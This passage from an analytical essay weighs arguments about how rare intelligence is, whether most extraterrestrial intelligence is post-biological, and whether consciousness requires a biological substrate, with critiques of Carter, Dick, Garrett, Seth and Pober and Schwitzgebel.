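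The first lineage to make a transition may also prevent others from following, either by occupying the available habitats or by changing the environment so that the transition cannot happen again. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and its descendants then added oxygen to the atmosphere. A transition that happened only once may therefore have been easy, but none of this shows that any particular transition was. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

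Their proposal does weaken Carter's timing argument. Suppose that the window for human-like intelligence to evolve opened 400 million years ago and will close a billion years from now. If we again treat its evolution as a single random event, an average wait of 400 million years fits the date when we evolved about 1.3 times as well as an extremely long average wait. The timing would then be practically no evidence that intelligence is rare.

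Even if low oxygen delayed the evolution of intelligence, intelligence could still be rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels were high enough, 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until they had. The results shifted towards faster transitions, but still gave more than a 60% probability that the chance of intelligence is below 10^-12. That figure again depends heavily on the log-uniform prior.

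### Telling the models apart

Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that each transition could have waited for the right conditions. But the gaps between the transitions are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left, which he considers "a remarkable coincidence" if there were no hard steps. He also argues that something must explain why no civilisation has visibly spread across space. Without hard steps, the explanation might be a condition that a planet either meets at the start or never meets, or an obstacle still ahead of us.

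The similar gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Hard steps have equal gaps on average, but in any one history the gaps should vary a great deal. With five hard steps in 5.4 billion years, the shortest of the four gaps between them would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.9 billion. The five candidates that Mills and colleagues consider most popular have gaps of about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, which is more regular than the hard-steps model would usually produce. Some researchers also use even spacing as a test when choosing candidates, so the pattern partly results from their choices.

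A second, independent case of a transition would rule out extremely long average waits, which an earlier date for the known case could hardly do. It would therefore be much better evidence, as it would be for the origin of life. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not exclude an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years. They do not count multicellularity in general as a hard step, because it evolved more than 40 times. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils may be the remains of other eukaryote-like cells, formed by separate mergers of microbes. Such cells are hard to recognise because an extinct lineage leaves no genes to compare.

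Geologists could also test whether each transition followed soon after its window opened. Animals are a promising case. Some estimates indicate that there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils, which would suggest that something else delayed them, while others indicate that oxygen reached the required level only shortly before they appeared. Settling this requires better measurements of ancient oxygen and of how much the first animals needed.

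Telescopes may provide evidence from other planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare even on planets like Earth. If photosynthesis that releases oxygen is the hard step, many planets might have atmospheres like early Earth's, but hardly any would have much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets. Finding them would be good evidence about the early steps, but an atmosphere like Earth's would not show that a planet had animals, let alone intelligence. Astronomers would need signs of technology to show intelligence. Finding little oxygen would not prove Carter right either, because Earth's size or composition might be what allowed its oxygen to build up.

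The hard-steps model also leads to a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time T increases as Tⁿ, so two steps would be about 40,000 times as likely over a red dwarf's lifetime. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as Earth, nearly all observers should live there. We do not, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some other factor makes those planets at least 10,000 times less favourable to complex life. Evidence that they are hospitable would count against the model, or against the assumption that we are typical observers.

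### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Octopuses and crows may already provide something like a second case of intelligence. Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but our existence did not require octopuses or crows to be clever. For the same reason, these animals matter to people who use evolution to judge how hard intelligence would be to engineer. Octopuses and some crows use tools, and crows solve problems that psychologists set them. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny marine worm with very little intelligence, so much of what octopuses can do must have evolved separately.

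Spiegel and Turner's calculation for a second origin of life on Mars can give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from octopus intelligence is. Suppose that animals had 500 million years in which to evolve octopus-like abilities independently of our line. If the average wait for such abilities was also 500 million years, the chance of their evolving at least once in that time was 63%. If the average wait was 100 billion years, the chance was 0.5%. One independent case therefore favours the shorter wait by a factor of more than 120. This level of intelligence is probably not a hard step once animals exist.

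Birds provide a weaker case because they are more closely related to humans. Brains have grown relative to bodies in both birds and mammals since the mass extinction about 65 million years ago. Hanson infers that if large brains depended on a hard step, that step probably came before the two groups separated, about 300 million years ago. Elephants are even closer relatives, since they and humans are both mammals and inherited much of the same brain structure.

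Even octopus intelligence did not evolve wholly independently of ours. All these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and even animals with only simple nerve nets can learn a little. The abilities of octopuses and the other intelligent animals are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence develops in animals that have nerve cells, but not about how easily nerve cells, animals or eukaryotes arise. These species also evolved on the same planet, with the same supply of oxygen.

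The other limitation is that octopuses, crows and elephants have not come close to developing technology such as radio telescopes. In his debate with Sagan, Mayr argued that only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved high intelligence, so it must be very improbable. Sagan replied that many different evolutionary routes could lead to high intelligence, and that together they might make it likely even if each was improbable. Mayr's count also overstates the number of independent chances for high intelligence to evolve, because most species were never plausible candidates and closely related species share most of their evolutionary history.

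The lack of a second human-level species is partly what we should expect whether or not intelligence is rare. The first species to develop technology will always find no earlier one, and ours has had technology too briefly to see whether another would follow. Mills and colleagues add that humans may have prevented rivals from developing, and may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. But Neanderthals were so closely related to us that they would hardly count as an independent case.

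Comparisons with other animals cannot rule out a hard step between their abilities and ours. Other animals use tools, solve problems and communicate, and Mills and colleagues regard many of the differences between them and humans as matters of degree. Others think that human language is different in kind, because people can combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, without limit. If that ability needed a rare combination of genetic changes, clever animals could be common on other planets while civilisations were almost absent.

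## The view that most intelligence is post-biological

Technological species, however rare, may not stay biological for long. Dick and several other researchers think that humanity is in an early and very short stage, which most other civilisations, if there are any, left long ago. On this view, Earth's history is a fair guide to how intelligence develops, though most intelligence is now unlike ours. Von Hoerner also had to choose which stage to generalise from, and he used first our present and then our probable future.

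### From radio to thinking machines

The astronomer Seth Shostak bases the argument on when people invented radio, around 1900, and the computer, in 1945, *Electronic E.T.* reports. Marketplace (2010) quotes him as expecting thinking machines within a few hundred years of radio, "at least if we're any example", and probably this century in our own case. Astronomers can hear a species only once it has radio, so if other species follow a similar timeline, astronomers have at most a few centuries to hear each one while it is still biological.

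The astronomer Martin Rees (2021), writing in The Conversation, compares this interval with the ages of stars. Life around a star older than the Sun could have had a head start of a billion years or more. If a civilisation is biological for 10,000 years and its machines then continue for a billion, someone who looks at a random moment in its history has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the biological stage.

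In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that a change to post-biological intelligence is to be expected because chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, perhaps to not much more than ours, and electronic computers do not have those limits. The philosopher Susan Schneider points out in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020, first published in 2016) that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. An AI can also back itself up and survive conditions that would kill an organism, including those of interstellar travel. Judging from "the only example we have", Schneider thinks the transition may take only a few hundred years.

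Schneider prefers "postbiological" to "artificial" because the line between biological and synthetic is not sharp. A species that made itself superintelligent by re-engineering its neurons would be postbiological in Schneider's sense but not under the definition used here, which requires built hardware. Schneider's claim is therefore somewhat easier to satisfy.

### Dick's Intelligence Principle

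In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) developed the argument from three premises. The first is that other civilisations could be very old. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took about 5 billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the first civilisations would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, and the first in our Galaxy 4 to 5 billion years ago.

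The second premise is that a technological civilisation lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer. Dick doubts that even a nuclear war would destroy civilisation everywhere. He cites estimates that an impact large enough to make civilisation collapse happens about every 300,000 years. He argues that a society with self-sufficient settlements in space could survive even the rarer impacts that cause mass extinctions, and so might last billions of years.

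The third premise is that cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution because it is much faster. Dick relies here on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that cultures change mainly because societies try to preserve and increase what they know and how well they can think. In Dick's words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that did not improve its intelligence would risk losing out to one that did.

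Dick concludes that a civilisation less than 100 years into its computer age will be biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may be a mixture of people and machines, and after 1,000 years it will almost certainly be post-biological. If the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and civilisations last about a billion, only one in a million is biological at any given time.

Dick says his argument assumes no more about how often intelligence evolves than the usual search for radio signals does. The argument is therefore compatible with intelligence being very rare. But if ours is the only technological species so far, the universe has no old civilisations and hardly any post-biological intelligence yet.

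Ćirković and Bradbury use the Intelligence Principle as a premise and ask where advanced civilisations would go. They assume that such civilisations want to process as much information as possible. The number of bits that a computer can process with energy E at temperature T has an upper limit:

I = E / (kT ln 2)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Because T is in the denominator, a computer at 10 kelvin could in principle process 30 times as many bits per joule as one at about room temperature (300 kelvin). Starlight warms the outer Galaxy less than the inner, so Ćirković and Bradbury expect advanced civilisations to migrate outwards until matter becomes too scarce.

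This follows from Dick's view and is not further evidence for it. Their argument does not require the civilisations to be machines. They say it makes little difference whether an advanced community consists of computers or merely owns them, and that post-biological evolution need not abandon living material.

### The ratio in one formula

All these versions compare how many biological and post-biological intelligences exist at a typical time. If technological species arise at a steady rate, the number alive at any moment is that rate multiplied by how long they last, just as the number of patients in a hospital depends on admissions and length of stay. The rate is the same for both kinds except that only some species have successors, so it cancels out:

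R = P × (Dₚ / D_b) × (Nₚ / N_b)

R is the ratio of post-biological to biological intelligence, and P is the chance that a technological species becomes post-biological. Dₚ and D_b are the average durations of the post-biological and biological stages. Nₚ and N_b are the average numbers of whatever we are counting per civilisation at each stage, and both are 1 if we are counting civilisations.

The optimistic inputs below are Dick's. The pessimistic ones combine a 1% chance of transition with two published figures. Dick reports that Sagan and Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, usually assumed that civilisations last about a million years. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI may destroy a civilisation and itself within 200 years.

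| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transition | 1 | 0.01 |
| Post-biological stage | 1 billion years | 200 years |
| Biological stage | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| Ratio of numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Result | 1 million to 1 post-biological | 500,000 to 1 biological |

The duration of the post-biological stage matters most. If we start from Dick's inputs and lower only the chance of transition to 1%, post-biological civilisations still outnumber biological ones by 10,000 to 1. If we instead lengthen only the biological stage to a million years, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. But if we shorten only the post-biological stage to 200 years, biological civilisations outnumber post-biological ones by 5 to 1.

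The formula uses the average duration, which can be far from the typical one. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 machine civilisations fail almost at once and one lasts a billion years. The average is then a million years, and with Dick's other inputs, post-biological civilisations outnumber biological ones 1,000 to 1. *SETI in 2020* (2021) describes a related result by Kipping and colleagues, who found that the first civilisation we contact will probably be much older than ours, even if most do not last long. But if a galaxy has had only a dozen civilisations, probably none of them is the one in 1,000 that lasts.

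### De Visscher's simulation

De Visscher drew each factor in the two versions of the Drake equation at random from a wide range, rather than using single values, and repeated this 100,000 times in each simulation. Most of the distributions were log-uniform, for example from 0.001 to 1 for the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence. In the base case, artificial civilisations last from 100 years to 10 billion years, with a median of 1 million. Biological civilisations have the same limits but a median of only 1,000 years, because they have many ways to destroy themselves.

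The simulation classifies the Galaxy as dominated by artificial intelligence if the number of artificial civilisations is above 1, even if there are more biological ones. It classifies the Galaxy as biological if only the number of biological civilisations is above 1, and as empty if neither number is. The table shows the base case and two variations.

| Median lifetime, biological / artificial (years) | Median number in Galaxy, biological / artificial | Galaxy artificial | Galaxy biological | Galaxy empty |
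|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1 million | 0.46 / 0.68 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 1 million / 1 million | 68 / 0.68 | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 1,000 / 100 million | 0.46 / 103 | 75% | 3% | 22% |

De Visscher calls the conclusion robust because artificial intelligence comes out ahead in every row. But in the second row, the Galaxy counts as artificial in 48% of runs even though the median number of biological civilisations is about 100 times the artificial number. The robustness comes largely from the rule for classifying the Galaxy. De Visscher defends this rule by arguing that machines would spread much faster than organisms, making long jumps between stars and then expanding locally. This may be right, but the simulation does not model it.

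The published numbers also suggest a harsher filter than the one De Visscher describes. With equal lifetimes, the artificial count is about a hundredth of the biological count at the bottom, middle and top of the distribution, but the stated ranges imply about a tenth at the median. If this discrepancy is a mistake, correcting it would strengthen De Visscher's conclusion.

For the observable universe, the probability of an artificial majority is above 99.5% in all three cases. A single artificial civilisation among about 10 billion galaxies is enough to meet this test, so the result mainly reflects the assumption that life is not extremely rare. De Visscher assumed this because models in which life needs more than the observable universe to arise are hard to test. With a median chance of life of about 4 in 10^18 per habitable planet, the universe was empty in about 70% of De Visscher's runs,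 artificial in 25% and biological in 5%.

### Civilisations, years and individuals

"Most intelligence" can refer to different totals. Suppose 1,000 technological species have arisen in the Galaxy, each with 10 billion members and a biological stage of 10,000 years. Suppose also that ten of them have machine successors that last 10 million years.

| What is counted | Biological | Post-biological | Majority |
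|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that have ever existed | 1,000 | 10 | Biological, 100 to 1 |
| Years of existence, added up over civilisations | 10 million | 100 million | Post-biological, 10 to 1 |
| Years lived by individuals, one mind per successor | 10^17 | 10^8 | Biological, a billion to 1 |
| Years lived by individuals, a trillion minds per successor | 10^17 | 10^20 | Post-biological, 1,000 to 1 |

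The short-interval argument is about which stage someone would find at a random time, so it compares how many years each stage lasts, not how many individuals it contains. Rees suggests that an extraterrestrial "civilisation" might be a single integrated intelligence, which would make post-biological individuals very scarce even if their civilisations lasted for billions of years. But Schneider notes that an AI can run in many places at once. Whether a million running copies count as one individual or a million is partly a matter of definition.

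When we count individuals, the ratio of machines to biological beings can therefore matter as much as how long each stage lasts, and we know even less about the ratio. We also need to count individuals when we ask why we are not machines ourselves.

Some cases are neither purely biological nor purely post-biological. *Expanding World Views* (2021) suggests that biological and machine intelligence may always be coupled, and that different forms can overlap in time and place. If people and machines live together for a billion years, the biological stage lasts as long as the post-biological one. The ratio of their durations is then 1, so only a difference in numbers could produce a post-biological majority.

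### An unfinished example

The inputs to the formula come from one civilisation that has not finished the transition. Humans have been a biological species with radio for about 125 years, which sets a lower limit on how long our stage lasts but no upper limit. Nobody has observed the end of such a stage, or any part of an independent post-biological one. Dick acknowledges that we are the only data point for how long civilisations last and that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, so we can't predict even our own near future. Rees and Livio also concede that conjectures about advanced life are much shakier than those about simple life.

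Applying the Poisson model that Spiegel and Turner used for the origin of life shows that the dates alone are weak evidence about the transition to post-biological intelligence. Suppose that the transition happens at a constant average rate once a species has radio. The chance that it is still unfinished after 125 years is 29% if the average wait is 100 years, 88% if it is 1,000 years, and practically 100% if it is a million years or if the transition never happens. The dates therefore slightly favour a slow transition over a fast one. Defenders of the view have to rely on what happened during those years, especially the progress of AI, which is better evidence that such machines can be built than that they will last.

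The selection effect is weaker here than for the origin of life, since observers could exist without anyone building AI. Events in the twentieth century are therefore some evidence about what technological species do. How much they should count depends on how uniform such species are, which is Mill's question again. *SETI in 2020* mentions a paper by Döbler that criticises radio searches for assuming that many species follow a common path of technological development. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether biological and artificial intelligence together are a generic outcome or a finely tuned accident.

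Physics provides a better reason than the dates to expect some uniformity. Signals would be faster in a transistor than in a neuron on any planet, much as the limit on cell size would hold for any cell. But this shows only what machines could do, not that other species would want to build them or that the machines would sustain themselves.

Shostak's argument supports the conclusion that some intelligence is post-biological, but not that most of it is. IFLScience quotes him as writing, "If we can do it, some extraterrestrials will have already done it", which is very plausible if there are enough civilisations.

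### Machines that destroy their makers

Garrett's 2024 paper argues most directly against the idea that machine civilisations last long. In his account, rival groups would use AI as a weapon before it became superintelligent, and the speed of AI could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that ended both the species and its machines. A later superintelligence might kill its makers deliberately. Garrett thinks settling other planets would reduce these risks, but AI develops much faster than space travel, so most civilisations would collapse before they could settle elsewhere.

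If machines killed their makers and then survived, the biological stage would be shorter and the post-biological majority larger, so this would not count against Dick's view. The objection works only if the machines also fail almost everywhere, since one long-lived exception in 1,000 was enough for a large majority in the calculation above. Garrett can reply that every species meets the same danger, but he gives no reason to think that the chance of survival is below one in 1,000 or one in a million.

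Garrett (2025) has since proposed a different explanation in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggesting that post-biological civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but detectable only briefly. Garrett (2026) repeats the model in a shorter form in *SETI's blind spot*. In the model, a civilisation becomes visible to us when its technology reaches some minimum level and disappears when its technology is about a million times better, which takes about 20 doublings. The civilisation is therefore visible for about 500 years if its technology doubles every 25 years, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and 20 years if it doubles every year. The model assumes steady exponential growth, and Garrett notes that physical limits, old beacons left running, or a deliberate halt to development could make the visible period longer.

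The 2024 and 2025 papers use nearly the same arithmetic. With optimistic values for the other factors, each multiplies 0.01 by a period of 100 to 200 years and finds one or two detectable civilisations in the Galaxy. The period is how long a civilisation survives in the 2024 paper and how long we could detect it in the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper therefore implies that post-biological intelligence hardly exists, while the 2025 paper allows it to be the majority. Both estimate the same number of detectable civilisations, so we cannot tell which is right from the absence of visible ones.

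The same problem affects an upper limit from Rahvar and Rouhani (2026). In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, they argue that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact implies that technological civilisations last at most about 5,000 years in the most optimistic scenario. If this limit applied to machines too, and the biological stage lasted 1,000 years, post-biological civilisations could outnumber biological ones by at most 5 to 1. But the limit does not apply to civilisations we could not have noticed.

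### Machines that remain tools

Machines may also never become independent. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) expects technological species to shrink in number and eventually die out, while their machines remain tools and never become conscious. It argues that conscious machines would have colonised the Galaxy and that we would have seen them. The conclusion does not follow, because whether a machine spreads need not depend on whether it is conscious. Rees and Livio, for example, think that machines might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" because natural selection would not have made them aggressive or expansionist.

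However, their reasoning makes the long durations they assume harder to justify. If machines do not inherit a drive to expand, they may not inherit a drive to survive either. Durable parts and backup copies make a billion years possible, but something has to repair the machines and find energy for all that time. Dick expects post-biological intelligences to be able to repair and improve themselves. De Visscher thinks a machine sent into space to help humanity survive would probably try to preserve itself too, because that would help it carry out its task. Defenders can add that machines without such a drive would soon disappear, so if persistent machines arise anywhere, they would dominate the average.

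Smithsonian Magazine reports another doubt, that machines can become only as smart as their designers. This would count against superintelligence, which the formula does not require. Machines no smarter than people could still become the majority if they lasted much longer.

According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the hard step is going from building AI to running a self-extending industry in space with little biological help. After that, expansion would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years, and Ivliev expects any old civilisation to send some, if only to preserve knowledge and life. Ivliev therefore infers that probably no civilisation close enough to reach us has passed this step. In the formula, P is small but Dₚ may be very large, so most intelligence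 across many galaxies could still be post-biological even if there is none of it in ours.

### Species that decline to build them

Other species might also choose not to make successors. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argues that societies should regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature, but Dick replies that such objections may weaken over longer periods. If restraint has a 1% chance of breaking down each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000. But the chance of a breakdown could fall if a society got better at enforcing its decision, and Dick's warning about competitors is weaker if a whole planet agrees.

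Restraint can lower the ratio of post-biological to biological intelligence in two ways. A species that has no successors adds no machines, and it may remain biological for a very long time. If nine in ten species make the transition after 1,000 years, their machines last a billion years, and the tenth species also lasts only 1,000 years, the ratio is 900,000 to 1. If the tenth species instead lasts 10 million years, the average biological stage rises to about a million years and the ratio falls to about 900 to 1. The machines would then have to last more than about 1.1 million years to be in the majority.

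## The view that minds may need biology, and the reply

Even if machine civilisations greatly outnumber biological ones, most minds could still be biological, because a machine might plan, talk and repair itself for a billion years without experiencing anything. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth separates intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is about what a system can do, such as achieve goals in many different environments. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system, which is probably true of a bat and probably not of a stone.

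Most of the dispute about biology concerns consciousness. Seth thinks some forms of intelligence may also depend on living material, but a good enough simulation of intelligence may itself be intelligence, because performance is what counts. For example, a computer that simulates a chess player can play chess. Seth thinks consciousness may be more like a rainstorm, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet.

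This does not affect the number of civilisations, but it could greatly affect the number of minds or observers. With Dick's inputs, post-biological civilisations outnumber biological ones by a million to one. If consciousness depends on the substrate, meaning the physical material, then machines of the same kind are probably either all conscious or all not. So if the probability that such machines are conscious is 10%, there is a 10% chance that nearly all conscious civilisations are post-biological and a 90% chance that none are, rather than a ratio of 100,000 to 1.

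### What living brains may do that chips cannot

Many philosophers accept functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Computational functionalism adds that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Seth and the philosophers Ned Block, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith all think people have accepted such views too readily.

Every being that people generally agree is conscious is a living animal. As with intelligence, counting such cases provides only weak evidence that biology is necessary. *Phenomenal Consciousness as Mode of Being* describes Block's framing of the problem, in which we can generalise from known conscious beings by starting either from the functions their brains perform or from the biological processes that perform them. The first approach favours conscious AI, while the second favours consciousness in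 simple animals. Humans have both the functions and the biology, so our own case fits either theory equally well, and anyone who thinks the biology matters needs a reason drawn from how brains work.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that evolution has entangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism. One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Seth adds that some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up, so the same electrical pulse may both carry a signal and help maintain the cell. Cao addresses whether other materials could reproduce the brain's organisation, but leaves open whether consciousness depends on it.

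In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) tries to connect biology to experience more directly. Nervous systems combine signals between individual cells with large-scale electrical rhythms, such as the brain waves an EEG records. In one experiment, researchers showed fruit flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the large one, and their brain activity matched its flicker. The researchers then activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the small object more attractive. The flies became more likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker.

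Godfrey-Smith conjectures that this combination of cell-to-cell signals and large-scale rhythms is central to experience. The experiment links the rhythms to attention, but it cannot show that they produce experience, or that flies have any. Block objects that if the rhythms mattered so much, flickering electric lights should have obvious effects on what we experience. Block suggests instead that consciousness may depend on how nervous systems constantly switch between electrical and chemical signalling. Godfrey-Smith replies that this switching may just be a good way to build a brain that can learn, and doesn't see how it would help explain experience.

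Seth starts from the fact that living cells continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make itself. On Seth's account, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and brains evolved to make such guesses to keep the body alive. Staying alive involves processes inside every cell, so a brain's functions may not be separate from its material at any level. Seth concludes that probably only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

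None of these proposals requires carbon. Seth allows that living systems with another chemistry might be conscious. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a conscious machine might not have to be alive, but would need hardware much more like a brain than today's computers are.

### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

In the best-known argument for conscious machines, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in detail, a surgeon replaces your neurons one by one with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so your behaviour never changes and you keep saying that you feel the same. It seems unlikely that your consciousness could switch off with a single chip, and odd that it could fade without your noticing. The conclusion is that the finished silicon brain would be conscious.

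Block objects that this assumes what it needs to show. If consciousness depends on neurons, it would change as they disappeared, even if behaviour did not. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) adds that you would report no change whether or not your experience was fading, because the chips would perfectly mimic whatever signals introspection relies on. Your report would therefore have a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it would not be evidence either way.

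Godfrey-Smith and Cao doubt that such chips are possible. A chip will differ from a neuron at least slightly, for example by a millisecond in its timing, and these differences add up over billions of cells. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done anyway. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change each time they are active, so comparing single responses misses differences that build up over time.

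These are good objections to the replacement argument, but Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that they don't show that consciousness needs biology. They also concern copies of human brains. An engineer who cannot reproduce an eagle's flight exactly may still build something that flies, a comparison from Sanford (2026), *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*.

### Three premises about other species

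Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, agree that nobody could copy a human brain in silicon, and argue for consciousness in other materials without assuming it. They call a property substrate flexible to the extent that different materials can realise it. A cup, for example, can be glass or ceramic but not air. Their argument has three premises:

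- The universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
- These species have substantially different substrates.
- Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.

If all three claims are true, consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates. A species is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, whether or not it is conscious. Substrates are substantially different if their basic molecular units differ, for example if they use different amino acids.

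| Premise | What it takes from Earth | What it takes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand species | Such a species can evolve | About a trillion observable galaxies, and published estimates of how common civilisations are |
| Different substrates | Life can use carbon compounds in water, and cells other than neurons can also signal to one another | Chemistry of other molecules, elements and solvents |
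| Some are conscious | Humans are conscious | No physical evidence, only the assumption that we are not special |

### Other chemistries for life

Life on Earth builds its proteins mainly from 20 amino acids. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a calculation that the elements in these molecules allow 10^54 different sets of amino acids. Most of those sets may be useless. Ours appears to be nearly optimal because its amino acids vary widely in size and in how strongly they repel water. This variety helps proteins fold into many shapes. But even an incomplete search found thousands of other sets that are optimal in these respects.

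Life could also use different elements. In all known life, large biological molecules have a carbon backbone, and other elements attached to it give each molecule its particular properties. Silicon might be one of these attached elements. No known organism uses it this way in nature, but researchers have induced a bacterial protein to form bonds between silicon and carbon. Silicon would be more useful in sulfuric acid, which is found in the clouds of Venus, than in water, because it forms a wider range of stable compounds in the acid, while most other elements form far fewer.

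Pober and Schwitzgebel report the finding that life based on a silicon backbone is "almost certainly impossible". Silicon forms long chains only in extreme cold, but attaching other elements to its basic units takes high temperatures. This limits what can evolve but not what engineers can build, because a computer chip does not depend on chains of silicon in a liquid.

A behaviourally sophisticated species would also need a large body and some organ to control it. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason for this to require our chemistry. Bacteria, fungi and plants send signals without neurons, and other molecules might support fast, adaptable signalling too.

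If there are a thousand such species, at least some very likely differ from us chemically. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of sharing our chemistry, the probability that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. But the definition of a substantial difference is broad enough to include a change of amino acids, and many people who think consciousness needs biology would accept that it could survive such a change.

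### The Copernican principle of consciousness

The argument for the third premise comes from *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026). Its central principle, a version of the principle of mediocrity, is that among behaviourally sophisticated entities "we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness". If a thousand species built cities and made long-term plans but only ours was conscious, we would be implausibly lucky. The principle holds only until there is evidence against it.

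Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of these species were, but less so if 20% were. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are conscious. They think it unlikely that all of these share our chemistry, because they expect any line between conscious and unconscious species to follow some important difference in abilities, and they see no reason why species with other chemistries should all lack some important ability.

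The size of the coincidence depends on how common our chemistry is. If 2% of the species share it and only they are conscious, we are very lucky. If 99% share it, there is no coincidence, although about ten species would still have a different chemistry. The thousands of alternative amino acid sets suggest that our exact set is uncommon, but ours is nearly optimal, which could mean that evolution often arrives at something similar. Nobody knows the share, so the argument relies heavily on the claim about abilities.

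A selection effect may also be at work, because a conscious being will always find that it is conscious, however rare consciousness is, just as observers always find life on their own planet. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens testing one species after another with a consciousness detector. They would be astonished if humans passed after every other species had failed, but we did not discover our own consciousness by testing a random species. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond by counting any behaviourally sophisticated species as an observer, conscious or not. Whether that is the right group to compare ourselves with depends on how we should reason from our own existence.

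The Copernican argument is also compatible with Seth's view. All thousand species evolved, so all of them are alive. If every living species of this kind is conscious and no machine is, we are not special among those species. The argument does count against the idea that consciousness needs neurons like ours, or our particular molecules.

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, argues that once we accept some differences in substrate, anyone who rules out others has to say why. Seth can point to self-maintenance, a less arbitrary boundary than a list of molecules. But Schwitzgebel also asks us to suppose that a computer matched a frog in all its abilities and in the broad organisation of its mind. Anyone who still denied that the computer was conscious would have to say that consciousness makes no difference to any important ability. Someone who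 thinks it does make a difference would instead have to show that computers could never acquire the ability in question. Schwitzgebel accepts that either view could be right, but thinks both need more argument.

### Are there a thousand species?

Carter, or anyone who thinks intelligence is extremely rare, could reject the Copernican argument's first premise. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume the thousand species more than they argue for them. They consider the number very conservative, since it amounts to one species per billion galaxies, and cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy. Their source for the survey is Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose own analysis suggested that intelligent life is rare.

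The premise does not look conservative under that analysis. If the observable universe has about 10^22 suitable sites, a thousand species would require a chance of about 10^-19 per site. With four evolutionary transitions, the probability that the chance exceeds 10^-24 was only 11%, so the probability of a thousand species must be below 11%. With two transitions, the probability of a thousand species would be between 25% and 68%. Anyone who shares the log-uniform prior behind these figures has no reason to grant the premise, although those who reject the prior can still accept it.

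Using the premise to show that intelligence is common would therefore beg the question. Pober and Schwitzgebel instead use it to show that consciousness is possible in other substrates. For that purpose, the species could be anywhere, including parts of space too distant for us to observe, so a large enough universe would satisfy the premise even if intelligence is extremely rare.

They also offer a version that requires less sophisticated behaviour. Suppose consciousness on Earth extends to all vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and some insects, and that an average galaxy has a million planets where animals of roughly that level evolve. A trillion galaxies would then have 10^18 such planets. This may persuade someone who thinks the only hard step is from clever animals to humans, but it will not persuade someone who thinks animals, or cells with a nucleus, are also extremely rare.

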